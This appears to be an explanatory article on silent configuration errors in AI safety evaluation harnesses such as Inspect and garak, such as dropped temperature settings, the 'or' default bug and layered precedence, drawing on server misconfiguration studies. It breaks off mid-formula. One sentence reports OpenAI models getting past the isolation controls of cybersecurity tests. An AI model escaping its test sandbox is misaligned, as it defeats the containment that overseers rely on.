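# Silent configuration errors in AI safety evaluations

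## What a safety evaluation sets, and what a silent configuration error is

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous, or will do it when asked. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes two kinds. Model safety evaluations examine only the model's output, for example to see whether the model can explain a virology protocol or how often it refuses to write malware. Contextual safety evaluations examine people using the model, for example by comparing how well testers plan a task with and without its help. Many of the measures in both are proxies, because evaluators do not carry out a real biological attack to find out whether a model would help.

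Software runs most tests of a model's output. An evaluation harness is a program that sends test prompts to a model, collects the answers and computes scores. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, garak and lm-evaluation-harness. A harness takes its settings from defaults in its own code, configuration files, environment variables, command-line options and the rules of the company that hosts the model. Sometimes these combine in a way that nobody intended, and the run still finishes without showing an error. The published result then comes from a different model, setting or set of tests than the one named in the report.

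Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model, roll it back or give it more autonomy, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. Governments rely on them too. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to run standardised evaluations, but doesn't specify their content. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a centre that evaluates frontier models in partnership with AI companies. In January 2026, NIST released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It addresses developers, deployers and outside evaluators, and includes procurement staff and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. Most of those readers never see the evaluation run, so they take the report's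 account of the settings on trust.

### One run, step by step

Suppose evaluators want to know how often model A gives real help to people who ask it for malware. They first name the target model, the one they want to measure. In Inspect, they do this with a command-line option. If they omit it, Inspect takes the name from an environment variable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's reference pages, and that variable may still hold the name of last week's model. Even the correct name may not establish which weights were tested. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), a self-audit of a study on prompt structure, the researchers queried models by name through one commercial service and could not prove which weights had produced the responses.

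The harness next loads the test prompts from a dataset or, in garak, from probes, which are modules that each send one family of prompts to look for one kind of failure. Which prompts it loads depends on the list of tests in the run and any cap on the number of items. Inspect's tutorial suggests a cap of 50 items while a test is still in development. If the cap stays on for the final run, the score is based on only 50 items.

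The harness usually wraps each question in a prompt template and often puts a system message, which contains standing instructions, before it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of developers, compared four public implementations of the same multiple-choice science test and found that each used a different template.

A model answers by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution. Sampling settings control the draw, and the best known is temperature. If the model gives token *i* a raw score *z*<sub>i</sub>, the chance of drawing that token is proportional to exp(*z*<sub>i</sub>/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. When *T* is close to 0, the model almost always draws the top-scoring token. At 1, the model's own probabilities apply, and above 1, unlikely tokens become more likely. Epoch AI's four implementations had three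 different default temperatures: 0, 0.5 and 1.

A target model that acts as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many turns, also needs an environment to act in. One hacking exercise in the Inspect manual puts the model in an isolated container with a command shell and Python, allows three attempts and stops after 30 messages. These are all settings, as are network access and safeguards, which can affect more than the score. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models got past the isolation controls of internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026.

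A grader then decides whether each answer counts as a failure. The grader (garak calls it a detector) may be a text-matching rule, a trained classifier or a language model. The verdicts can change with the grader, and evaluators may not expect the harness's default. With Inspect's ready-made model graders, the model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluators name another model.

Finally, the harness turns the verdicts into a score, often an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial attempts that draw a failing answer. Someone also has to choose how to score calls that never returned an answer. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried each failed call up to three times and marked it wrong if it still failed, so some hosts lost points merely for limiting traffic. In a safety test, failed calls would probably make a model look safer instead, because a grader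 that looks for harmful text finds none in an empty reply.

In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 57 harnesses and sorted this work into five stages: provisioning, specification, execution, assessment and reporting. They classified 16,560 problems that users had posted on the harnesses' public issue pages, and 41.4% fell under specification, the stage where evaluators connect the models, datasets and judges.

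### Requested, resolved and observed

A single run has three configurations, and a setting can have a different value in each. The requested configuration is the settings the evaluators meant to use, and usually the ones they report. The resolved configuration is what the harness holds after combining all its sources, using rules for which source takes precedence and what to fill in when a value looks empty. The observed configuration is what the outputs and logs show was used in the run, including the model that produced each answer.

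A silent configuration error is an unintended difference between the requested configuration and what ran, with no error message and no warning that anyone noticed. In the malware test, the report gives a result for model A at temperature 0. The harness sent that value, but the hosting service ignored it and ran model A at its default temperature for every answer.

Something very close to this happened in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment that gave 38 language models a graduate economics exam. The researcher sent temperature 0 with every call. OpenAI's reasoning models do not support that parameter, and a direct call to OpenAI would have returned an error. But the study's calls went through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts. OpenRouter accepted the calls and discarded the temperature, so the models sampled at their internal default. Had the researcher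 not discovered and disclosed this, the paper would have stated a temperature that a whole family of models never used.

The gap can also arise inside the evaluation software. COMET, a tool for scoring translations, has an option that accepts the value "sparsemax", a mathematical function. Zhao and colleagues report that two of its model classes fail to pass the option on, so the underlying code falls back on a different function, softmax. The value passes every format check, but the scores differ from what the documentation leads users to expect.

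Epoch AI encountered a third variant with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights and three levels of reasoning effort. One host, Amazon Bedrock, did not receive the right level from OpenRouter, and the model performed the same at all three. Sometimes nobody can tell which settings a model ran with. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested temperature 0.5 for every model. The developer of kimi-k2.5, one of those models, lists its temperature as fixed, and the gateway does not report the value it applied.

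| Case | Requested | Resolved | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrong and More Confident*, OpenAI reasoning models | temperature 0 | temperature 0 | the model's default |
| COMET, two model classes | sparsemax | softmax | softmax |
| Epoch AI, gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock | low, medium or high effort | low, medium or high effort | same performance at every level |
| *The psychophysics of affect*, kimi-k2.5 | temperature 0.5 | temperature 0.5 | unknown |

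For COMET, a printout of the values actually in use would have exposed the problem. In the other rows, the evaluators' own software held the right value, so a log of it would have shown nothing wrong. Only evidence from the host, such as the answers or the data sent back with them, could reveal a mismatch.

It is hard to say how often silent configuration errors occur. Zhao and colleagues attributed 6.95% of the problems they classified to configuration errors, meaning values that fail to propagate, go missing or have unsuitable defaults. That figure does not estimate how common silent errors are, because it includes obvious failures and misses every error that no user noticed.

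### Correct arithmetic about the wrong thing

Suppose model A gives harmful help in 2% of its answers at the default temperature and in none at temperature 0. Its host doesn't apply the requested temperature of 0, so the harness correctly counts 2%, but the result is labeled as temperature 0. Anyone who compares it with a result of 0% for model B, whose host does apply the setting, will conclude that B is safer, even though the two models might behave identically under identical settings.

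Methodologists would call this a failure of internal validity. Lancaster University's *Internal validity* defines the term as the degree to which differences between groups in an experiment come from the variables the experimenter manipulated rather than from extraneous factors. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the concept to trials in which people work with or without AI, and recommends that researchers pin the model version, since an update during the study can produce a difference by itself. The same reasoning applies to tests with no human participants. A single score has no comparison group, but people almost always compare it with the score of another model or an earlier version, or with a release threshold. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that people often present scores as properties of a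 model when they are properties of the model and its harness configuration together.

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports a success rate that was calculated correctly from the wrong data. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark that grades an agent partly by comparing the database it leaves behind with the one a reference solution would produce. To make the comparison, the grading function runs the reference solution on that same database and never restores it. The function's first verdict is correct, but Chen's harness then graded each episode again, this time reading the reference solution's database instead of the agent's. Over 4,320 episodes, the recorded success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%, and a different agent ranked first. Strictly speaking, the fault was in how two pieces of software worked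 together, since no setting had a wrong value. But it shows how large such an error can be while every number still looks plausible.

Experimental psychologists guard against a related problem with a manipulation check, which is evidence that the intended treatment took effect. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, trace the advice to use one to one of the first articles on laboratory experiments, in which Festinger called it "a worthwhile precaution". One of their examples is Schachter's research on whether anxious people seek company. A stern experimenter in a white coat told participants to expect electric shocks, and the participants then rated their own anxiety. The threat raised anxiety in the first experiment, but not significantly overall in the follow-ups. Without the ratings, Schachter would have mistaken participants who were not especially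 anxious for an anxious group.

Temperature 0 is a treatment in this sense, and the exam study includes a check on it. The researcher sent GPT-5.5 a temperature of 1.5 through the gateway. OpenAI should have refused the request if the setting had reached the model, but a normal answer came back. Another check gave weaker evidence. Two identical requests to DeepSeek R1 at temperature 0 produced different derivations, which fits DeepSeek's documentation (the parameter "will also have no effect"). However, El Filali and Bedar note that hardware and numerical precision can also change a model's output. The study's eight test calls cost less than one cent in total.

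Hauser and colleagues are wary of manipulation checks because asking people how anxious they feel can change how anxious they are. This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models. The exam study's gateway handles each request in isolation, so a separate test call doesn't affect the next one. But a check can still interfere with the test when the two share an environment. In Chen's case, computing the grade altered the database.

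### Neighbouring problems

Evaluators sometimes depart from their standard settings on purpose. *DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a biosecurity test of 15 models, reports using a temperature of 0.3 wherever the vendor allowed it and sending no temperature to Anthropic's models or GPT-6 Astra. The software for *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) drops or replaces any parameter that a provider rejects, and records this in every result file. If either team had not disclosed this, its report would have been incomplete, but the team would still have known the actual settings and could have told a reviewer who asked. A reviewer cannot find a silent error by asking, because the evaluators believe the wrong value and will give it in good faith.

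The distinction is less clear when nobody chose a value for a setting. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in code that calls language models, includes leaving the temperature unset, because defaults differ between providers and may change over time. Evaluators who neither set nor report a temperature have written an incomplete report. If they report "temperature 0" because they wrongly assume that is the default, they have made a silent configuration error.

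Random variation also affects scores, since the same model under the same settings will score differently from one run to the next. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than it saw with a single implementation. A wrong setting that changed the score by five points could easily go unnoticed within that range. Random variation shrinks as evaluators add questions and repeats, but the error from a wrong setting remains. Statisticians can also put error bars on random variation, and NIST has published methods for doing so, which it tested on 22 models. The simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show a similar effect for the choice of prompt and judge. With more test items, ordinary confidence intervals missed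 the true value more often, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended on choices they didn't account for. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* treats the two problems separately for this reason. Disagreement between its runs limits how much anyone can infer from the outputs, whereas its 60-second timeout was a defect of the instrument that was enough by itself to make models look unavailable.

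Finally, a test can run exactly as its designers intended and still measure the wrong concept. A multiple-choice quiz on virology, for example, may be weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, even if every setting is correct. This is a question of construct validity, the subject of *Measuring what Matters* (2025), whose recommendations include studying a model's wrong answers to see whether they reflect the ability being tested or something else. *Principles and Guidelines* calls a sound measurement of a poorly chosen outcome "a credible answer to the wrong question". Zhao and colleagues treat the soundness of a benchmark and the reliability of the software that runs it as independent problems, and the two need different remedies. A critic can dispute a poor choice of concept by reading the published design, which would not reveal a dropped temperature setting.

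## What studies of software misconfiguration have found

Computer scientists have studied misconfiguration in web servers, databases and storage systems since the early 2000s. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reviews 60 papers from 2003 to 2024 on finding and diagnosing such errors. Until 2012, almost all of this research dealt with crashes and other failures that users could easily see. Work on less visible symptoms, such as slow performance, grew only afterwards. The later work is more relevant to AI evaluations, because a silent configuration error doesn't stop the run.

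### Wrong values that break no rule

*An Empirical Study on Configuration Errors in Commercial and Open Source Systems* (Yin, Ma and colleagues, 2011) was one of the first surveys of real misconfigurations. It covers 546 cases, 309 from a commercial storage product with thousands of customers and 237 from four open-source systems: the CentOS operating system, the MySQL database, the Apache web server and the OpenLDAP directory server. Depending on the system, 70.0% to 85.5% of the cases were mistakes in setting a parameter. Most of the rest involved incompatible or badly configured components.

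Between 38.1% and 53.7% of the parameter mistakes were illegal values, which clearly broke a rule about format or content. An automatic checker could have caught those. The remaining 46.3% to 61.9% were legal values that were wrong for what the user wanted to do. Mistakes of this kind can easily occur in an evaluation. For example, someone could leave the temperature at 1 when they meant to use 0, or enter the name of last week's model instead of this week's.

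Checking settings separately also misses conflicts between them. In 12.2% to 29.7% of the parameter mistakes, the values of different parameters were inconsistent. Between 21.7% and 57.3% of all the misconfigurations involved settings outside the system under study, some on a different machine.

Liu and colleagues later assembled a larger collection from help forums, mailing lists and issue trackers. They started with 168,054 posts about MySQL, Apache, the web server Nginx, the data-processing system Hadoop and other software, then used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,313. They kept 772 cases in which the person asking had accepted an answer and a configuration change had solved the problem. Two people independently classified each case, and the team settled on four root causes.

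| Root cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 171 | A MySQL user sets a read buffer larger than the largest packet allowed |
| Resource unavailability | 272 | Apache tries to connect to a port where no program is listening |
| Component integration error | 100 | Nginx needs a newer version of OpenSSL than the operating system supplies |
| Misread semantics | 259 | A user raises PHP's upload limit while Nginx enforces a lower one |

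These counts add up to 802, so the shares that Liu and colleagues calculate from them (22%, 35%, 13% and 34%) are only approximate.

Misread semantics covers settings that pass every check but don't do what the user thinks they do. One MySQL user tried to turn off network connections by commenting out the lines that set the port and address. MySQL used its default network settings instead. The user hadn't changed skip-networking, the option that turns connections off.

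In 112 of the 259 cases of misread semantics (43%), the software silently behaved differently from what the user expected, often with no message or hint about a fix. Liu and colleagues give the same number, 112 of 772 (14.5%), for cases in the whole collection where the feedback was too poor to diagnose the problem. The two groups can't be identical, because the second includes the OpenSSL mismatch, a component error that did produce a message, though only "The connection was reset". One in seven is therefore a rough figure for how often the software gave too little help to people who already knew that something was wrong.

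### What programs do with a setting they cannot use

Duplicated configuration can stop one program and go unnoticed in another. A Hadoop user who had copied configuration files from the internet ended up with the main configuration block twice in each of four files. Hadoop stopped with a fatal error, so the user lost some time but knew about the mistake. According to Liu and colleagues, when an Nginx user sets the option try_files twice, Nginx discards one of the values without an error or a warning. The server still works, and the configuration file still contains both values.

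*Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to study such reactions without waiting for complaints. Its tool, SPEX, analyses a program's source code to infer the rules each setting must obey. A developer first marks where the program loads its parameters, which took fewer than ten lines of annotation for most of the systems. SPEX then follows each value through the code. If the program converts the value to a 32-bit integer, SPEX infers that the parameter must be a 32-bit integer. If the program passes the value to a call that opens a file, the parameter must be a file path. OpenLDAP's code raises the parameter index_intlen to 4 when it is lower and cuts it to 255 when it is higher, so SPEX infers a valid range of 4 to 255. If the code uses one parameter only inside a branch that another parameter switches on, SPEX records that the first depends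 on the second.

Xu and colleagues ran SPEX on a commercial storage system and six open-source servers. It inferred 3,800 rules for more than 2,500 parameters, and for most of the systems, over 90% of the rules were correct. A companion tool, SPEX-INJ, then generated misconfigurations that broke these rules. It wrote them into a configuration file one at a time, started the program and ran the program's own functional tests. They counted a reaction as bad if something went wrong and the program did not identify the faulty parameter by name, value or location.

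The researchers found 743 cases in which a program reacted badly to a configuration error. The program crashed or hung in 26 cases, quit without identifying the error in 35 and failed a functional test in 83. It changed the setting without telling the user in 378 and ignored the setting in 221. In these last two groups, which make up 599 cases (81%), the program started, passed its tests and ran with settings that differed from those in the configuration file.

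Some of the substitutions were drastic. The storage system read a log size of "9G" as 9 bytes. Squid, a web proxy, treated its on/off settings as off unless the value was exactly "on", so a user who wrote "yes" or "enable" switched the feature off. OpenLDAP cut an index_intlen of 300 to 255, and the limit wasn't in its manual.

The 81% is a share of bad reactions and leaves out every injected error that a program reported properly, so it doesn't mean that servers mishandle four mistakes in five. It also doesn't measure how often real users make these mistakes, because SPEX-INJ generated them. The count includes repeats of the same flaw, since the 743 reactions trace back to 448 places in the code. Squid alone accounts for 173 of the 378 silent changes. The experiment does show that mature, widely used programs can pass their own tests while ignoring a setting.

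By the time of publication, developers had confirmed or fixed 317 of the 378 silent changes, but only 4 of the 221 ignored settings. Some reports were still under investigation, and some developers didn't accept that there was a problem. One wrote of the settings in question, "Most users never adjust these values. Those who do, read the code." Others pointed to the manual, which is 4,502 pages long for the MySQL version in the study. The developers have a point, since a setting that belongs to a disabled feature should have no effect, but this becomes a problem when the user doesn't know that the feature is disabled.

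### Settings that depend on other settings

Many of the ignored settings had no effect because of another setting. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Discovering Software Configuration Dependencies in Cloud and Datacenter Systems*, catalogued such dependencies in 16 systems, eight from the software stack around Hadoop and eight from the cloud platform OpenStack. They searched the manuals and configuration files for parameters mentioned together, then checked each candidate in the source code, which left 521 dependencies of five types.

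| Type | How the settings are linked | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One setting decides whether the program uses another | 263 |
| Value relationship | One setting limits the values another may take | 163 |
| Default value | An empty setting takes its value from another | 56 |
| Behavioural | The program uses several settings together in one operation | 23 |
| Overwrite | The program replaces one setting with the value of another | 16 |

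Default-value dependencies are a kind of fill-in-if-empty rule. HDFS, Hadoop's file system, has two parameters that name directories for its internal records, dfs.namenode.edits.dir and dfs.namenode.name.dir. In simplified form, the code that looks up the first one works like this:

```
if edits_dir is empty:
    use name_dir instead
```

If an administrator has never set the first directory, changing the second one moves both. Similarly, Inspect's model graders default to the model under test, so evaluators who switch from model A to model B without specifying a grader also change the grader.

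An overwrite dependency doesn't wait for an empty value. YARN, the part of Hadoop that allocates computing resources, stores data in HDFS. HDFS has its own setting for how its clients should retry a failed request, but YARN replaces it:

```
policy = get("yarn.resourcemanager.fs.state-store.retry-policy-spec")
set("dfs.client.retry.policy.spec", policy)
```

Someone can set the HDFS option correctly and see the right value in the file, but YARN will still use its own value. Eleven of the 16 overwrite dependencies were between two components, which makes them harder to spot for anyone who knows only one of the two.

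Chen and colleagues also examined what happens when settings violate one of the 163 value relationships, for example when a minimum exceeds a maximum. The program had no check in 29 cases and checked only after startup in 68. When the program corrected the values itself, it did so without a log message in 32 of 40 cases in Hadoop and 7 of 10 in OpenStack. For control dependencies, the most common type, the researchers found checking code or feedback in only 13 cases.

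The team wrote a tool, cDep, that looks for the same patterns directly in compiled code, and ran it on the eight Hadoop-related systems. It found 448 dependencies that the manual search had missed. Of these, 423 appeared nowhere in the documentation, so reading the documentation more closely would not have helped much. About 6% of cDep's reports were false alarms. The tool was weakest on overwrite dependencies, in which a program discards a value that the user set. It found only 3 of the 16 that the researchers already knew about, mainly because some projects replace settings in improvised ways, such as matching part of a parameter's name.

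### Settings that are written down and have no effect

Zhang, Piskac and colleagues (2021), in *Static Detection of Silent Misconfigurations with Deep Interaction Analysis*, introduced the term "silent misconfiguration" for a setting that a user has written down and that changes nothing. This is narrower than a silent configuration error, which can also be a setting that takes effect with the wrong value. Their leading example comes from an Apache user who wanted to admit visitors from one country but keep out certain proxy servers inside it:

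```
order deny,allow
allow from country.com
deny from proxy.country.com
```

The first line makes Apache apply the deny rules before the allow rules, and the later match overrides the earlier one. A visitor from a proxy the file is meant to block matches both rules, so Apache lets the visitor in and the third line has no effect. Each line is valid, and a colleague reviewing the file would probably conclude that it blocks the proxies.

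The researchers built a tool called ConfigX to find such lines. It first adds every omitted default to the user's file, because these defaults can disable settings the user wrote. For instance, Apache's redirect rules do nothing unless the RewriteEngine option is on, and it is off by default.

ConfigX derives its rules from the program's source code. For each parameter, it traces which blocks of code run only when that parameter has a particular value, and compares the blocks. If the program reads setting A only inside a block that runs when B has a non-default value, the default value of B disables A. If the block for B assigns a new value to a variable that the block for A had already set, B overwrites A. A logic solver discards any rule whose two pieces of code could never both run. Finally, ConfigX checks the completed file against the remaining rules.

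The tool derived 151 rules for Apache, the file-transfer server vsftpd and the database PostgreSQL. It used them to check 457 configuration files from GitHub, Stack Overflow and an existing benchmark, and reported 2,233 silent misconfigurations, or nearly five per file. Most of these repeat a few patterns. The Apache ordering rule accounted for 965, and vsftpd settings that a default had disabled accounted for another 900. Some may be harmless, and one user had deliberately kept a setting that had no effect as a note to other developers.

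Zhang and colleagues say they found no false positives, but one of their vsftpd examples looks like one. They say one setting overwrites a variable set by another. However, the operator in their printed code adds a second flag to the variable without removing the first, so both settings should work. ConfigX reported 105 vsftpd overwrites, and some of those may be wrong for the same reason. The Apache ordering problem doesn't depend on the vsftpd code.

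The team also studied 27 Apache cases that users had reported on forums. Interactions between settings caused 20 of them. In 19 of the 27 cases the user got no message, and in the other eight the messages did not name the setting responsible. One user whose redirects were failing got advice to raise a limit on internal recursion, which had nothing to do with the cause.

Silent misconfigurations can also last a long time. The researchers reported 160 of their detections to the files' owners. Nineteen replied, and 16 of those confirmed the problem. The errors had been in the files for more than two years on average, and the oldest for more than five. Owners who replied generally fixed the problem within two days of being told, though they may not be typical.

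### How far this applies to AI evaluations

These percentages don't transfer to AI safety evaluations. They vary widely even among servers, from 21.7% to 57.3% for external settings in Yin and colleagues' survey, and there is no reason to expect any particular figure for an evaluation harness. The mix of causes would probably differ too. Unavailable resources are the largest group in Liu and colleagues' collection, and many of those problems, such as a missing file of test prompts, would stop an evaluation outright.

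The mechanisms transfer much better, because they already occur in evaluation software. The gateway in the economics exam study accepted a temperature of 0 and then discarded it, a behavior Xu and colleagues had recorded 221 times in servers. COMET silently replaced a valid setting, sparsemax, with softmax. These are individual cases, though, and don't show how often such errors happen.

It is hard to estimate how common silent errors are from the server studies because their cases came from problems people had reported. Yin and colleagues drew theirs from a company's database of customer issues and from public forums and mailing lists, according to Xu and colleagues, who reused part of the data. Liu and colleagues included only cases with an accepted answer, and the 27 Apache cases came from people who had asked for help. People don't report errors they haven't noticed, so all three samples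 undercount silent errors. SPEX-INJ and ConfigX don't depend on complaints, and both found many silent errors. Their figures aren't comparable with Liu and colleagues' one in seven because they count different things, but the contrast is what one would expect if most silent errors never reach a help forum.

Misconfiguration is also easier to notice in a server than in a safety evaluation, because people know what a server is supposed to do. If an upload fails, a redirect doesn't happen, or a proxy that should be blocked gets through, somebody complains. A safety evaluation outputs a number, and nobody knows the correct number in advance. A failure rate of 2% doesn't look wrong, even if the correct figure is zero. SPEX-INJ could classify reactions only because each server came with tests that specified correct behaviour, and no such test exists for how often a new model ought to refuse.

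Evaluators might be better than server administrators at noticing silent errors. They are often specialists, they can read transcripts, and they would notice an odd batch of empty or garbled replies. When they test an older model, earlier published scores give them a rough idea of what to expect. But evaluators are more likely to look for errors after a surprising score than after an expected one, so they would probably miss a misconfiguration that makes a model look about as safe as its developers had hoped. On balance, silent errors are likely to make up a larger share of configuration errors in evaluations than in the server studies, and to last longer, though these data are not enough to estimate the size of the difference.

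The tools from these studies are harder to apply to AI evaluations than the lessons are. SPEX works within one program, but relationships between different programs accounted for 8% to 26% of the past parameter errors that Xu and colleagues reviewed in four systems. ConfigX needs source code written in C, and an evaluation often sends its settings to a hosting company whose code the evaluators can't see. OpenStack's components communicate through programming interfaces, as an evaluation and its host do, and Chen and colleagues found only three dependencies between them, compared with 94 between the Hadoop-related systems. However, the researchers could read the code on both sides of each interface, and their count would not have included a host's private rule about which parameters to accept. The low count is therefore weak evidence that clean interfaces keep an evaluation's settings from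 interfering with one another.

Zhang and colleagues point out a different limitation of configuration tests, such as those in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), which is that they rely on a visible failure at run time. Injecting errors on purpose is more promising, since the tester only needs to know how the software should respond. The exam researcher's test call to GPT-5.5 was a small-scale example of error injection.

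## How layered settings become one configuration

Evaluation harnesses combine their settings in much the same way as Hadoop or Apache. Several layers can each supply a value for the same option, and a precedence rule decides which value the run uses:

```
for each option:
    go through the layers from highest precedence to lowest
    take the value from the first layer that sets the option
    if no layer sets it, fill in a default
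```

Some programs do the opposite, loading the lowest layer first and letting each later one overwrite it. Both methods give the same result if they treat the same layers as setting the option. Most problems start because a layer can omit an option, or give it the value null, an empty string, zero or false, and programmers disagree about which of these count as setting it.

### Zero, null and nothing at all

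This line of Python supplies a default temperature:

```
temperature = temperature or 1.0
```

The programmer means "use the evaluator's temperature if there is one, and otherwise 1.0". Python's "or" returns the value on the left if Python treats that value as true, and the value on the right if not. Python treats 0 as false, along with an empty string and None, its word for null. A missing temperature becomes 1.0, as intended, but a request for 0 also becomes 1.0, and 0 is the value evaluators choose when they want the most repeatable answers. The line keeps any other temperature, even 0.01.

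Two other rules are common. One fills in the default only when the value is null, and the other only when the layer doesn't mention the option at all. With a default of 1.0, the three rules give these results:

| What the layer contains | `value or 1.0` | Default only if null or absent | Default only if absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| null | 1.0 | 1.0 | null |
| empty string | 1.0 | empty string | empty string |
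| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| false | 1.0 | false | false |

The last row matters for on/off options. If a feature is on by default and the code uses "or", nobody can switch it off.

Coveo, a company that sells search software, ran into the "or" bug while evaluating Amazon's Nova models. Its engineers always set the temperature to 0, yet Nova's answers to the same question changed drastically from one call to the next. They first suspected the model, so they asked Nova Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for a random number ten times each at temperature 0. Only GPT-4.1 gave the same number every time. The engineers then tried Nova Lite at temperatures from 0 to 1. Its answers at 0 were about as varied as at 0.6 or 0.7, but they became much more consistent at 0.0000000001. Finally, the engineers looked at the request and found that it contained no temperature, so Amazon's Bedrock service had been using its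 default of 0.7.

The fault was in LangChain AWS, a library that passes requests to Bedrock. These two lines of LangChain's code choose between a value that comes with a single call and one that the program stored when it set up the model (the stored values begin with "self"):

```
"temperature": temperature or self.temperature,
"topP": self.top_p or topP,
```

When a call sets the temperature to 0, the first line uses the stored value instead. That value is null unless someone has filled it in, and the library leaves null values out of the request. If Coveo had stored the 0 at set-up, it should have reached Bedrock, because "or" returns the right-hand value even when that value is 0. The second line handles top-p, a setting that limits the draw to the most likely tokens, and reverses the precedence, so the stored value overrides the one in the call. The library's tracing code looks up the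 temperature in a third way, which keeps the 0, so a trace of Coveo's calls would have recorded a temperature of 0 while Bedrock was using 0.7.

LangChain's maintainers merged a fix on 14 January 2026. Four months later, the developers of Agno, a framework for building AI agents, fixed the same mistake. According to Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026), the framework had dropped an explicit 0 for temperature, top-p or top-k from requests to Claude models, which then ran at a default near 1.0. *Bug*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a settings page where a temperature of 0 reverted to 1.0 after a refresh, and the user who posted it guessed at the same cause. The idiom is harmless where zero is not a meaningful value, as in the line `batch_size or "auto"` in Oumi, a platform for training and evaluating models.

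The usual repair is to test for null explicitly. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for attacking AI systems in order to test them, does this. According to PyRIT's *Default Values*, it keeps 0, False and an empty string, and fills in a default only if the caller omits the parameter or passes None. This leaves no obvious way to ask for no value at all. Inspect's task_with() function, which adapts an existing test, marks omitted arguments with a special value, NOT_GIVEN, so that None can clear whatever the test had set. If a test has a limit of 50 messages and an evaluator passes None, Inspect removes the limit, whereas PyRIT's rule would apply any registered default.

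A blank can even mean different things within one file. garak's settings files use YAML, a plain-text format in which an option with nothing after the colon is null. A blank "seed" means that the run has no fixed seed. A blank "target_name" means that garak uses a default for that type of target, which may not be the model the evaluators intended to test. A blank "confidence_interval_method" means that garak calculates no confidence intervals, although it does calculate them if the line is missing. Someone who tidies the file by deleting options left blank would therefore turn confidence intervals on.

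Sometimes no layer in the harness sets an option, so the model's provider supplies a default. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found this in aisev, an open-source safety evaluation tool from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The tool calls its grader without a temperature or a seed, so the provider uses its default temperature of 1.0. When Tamba ran identical gradings 20 times, the verdicts on answers close to the line between pass and fail disagreed in up to about 50% of runs. Researchers who know about such a default can easily disclose it. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, lists the temperature of one of its two graders as "API default (1.0); no temperature set".

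### garak's five layers

NVIDIA's garak has a simple hierarchy. It dates from a design discussion in which leondz (2023), in *config file*, proposed the order "plugin code < base config < site config < run config < cli params". NVIDIA's *Configuring garak* gives the same five layers today:

| Layer, lowest first | Where it is | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin code | the Python class of each probe, detector or other plugin | the plugin's developers |
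| Core file | garak.core.yaml, inside the installed package | garak's maintainers |
| Site file | garak.site.yaml, in the user's configuration folder | whoever uses garak on that machine |
| Run file | any file named with the --config option | the evaluators, for one run |
| Command line | options such as --generations | the evaluators, for one run |

Most parts of garak are plugins, including the probes, the detectors and the generators that connect it to a model. Each plugin has a dictionary called DEFAULT_PARAMS, which lists the options that users can change and a default for each. When garak loads the plugin, it goes through the dictionary:

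```
for each name in DEFAULT_PARAMS:
    if the supplied configuration has a value for name, use that
    otherwise use the value in DEFAULT_PARAMS
```

A configuration file can configure a whole module of plugins or a single class within it. A temperature set under "openai" applies to every generator in that module, but a temperature set one level down, under "OpenAIGenerator", overrides it for that class.

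The option "generations" sets how many times garak sends each prompt. Published sources give three different defaults for it. NVIDIA's guide shows a printout for one probe with a default of 1. The same guide reproduces the core file, which sets the option to 5. An older copy of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, the introduction to the project's code, gives 10.

In the current release, 0.18.0, the default number of generations is 5, according to both the core file and NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* as published with that version. The 1 in the plugin code doesn't contradict this, because plugin code is the lowest layer and the core file overrides it. (The printout comes from version 0.10.0, dated September 2024, so the probe may have changed since.) The figure of 10 is out of date. An evaluator can override the 5 with a site file, override the site file with a run file,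 and override them all by adding "--generations 20" to the command.

These differences can change a verdict. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of attempts, the expected attack success rate is *p* whether garak sends each prompt once or ten times. But garak also marks a result as FAIL if any attempt produces the unwanted behaviour. For *n* prompts with *k* generations each, and treating the answers as independent, the chance of at least one failure is

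1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nk*</sup>

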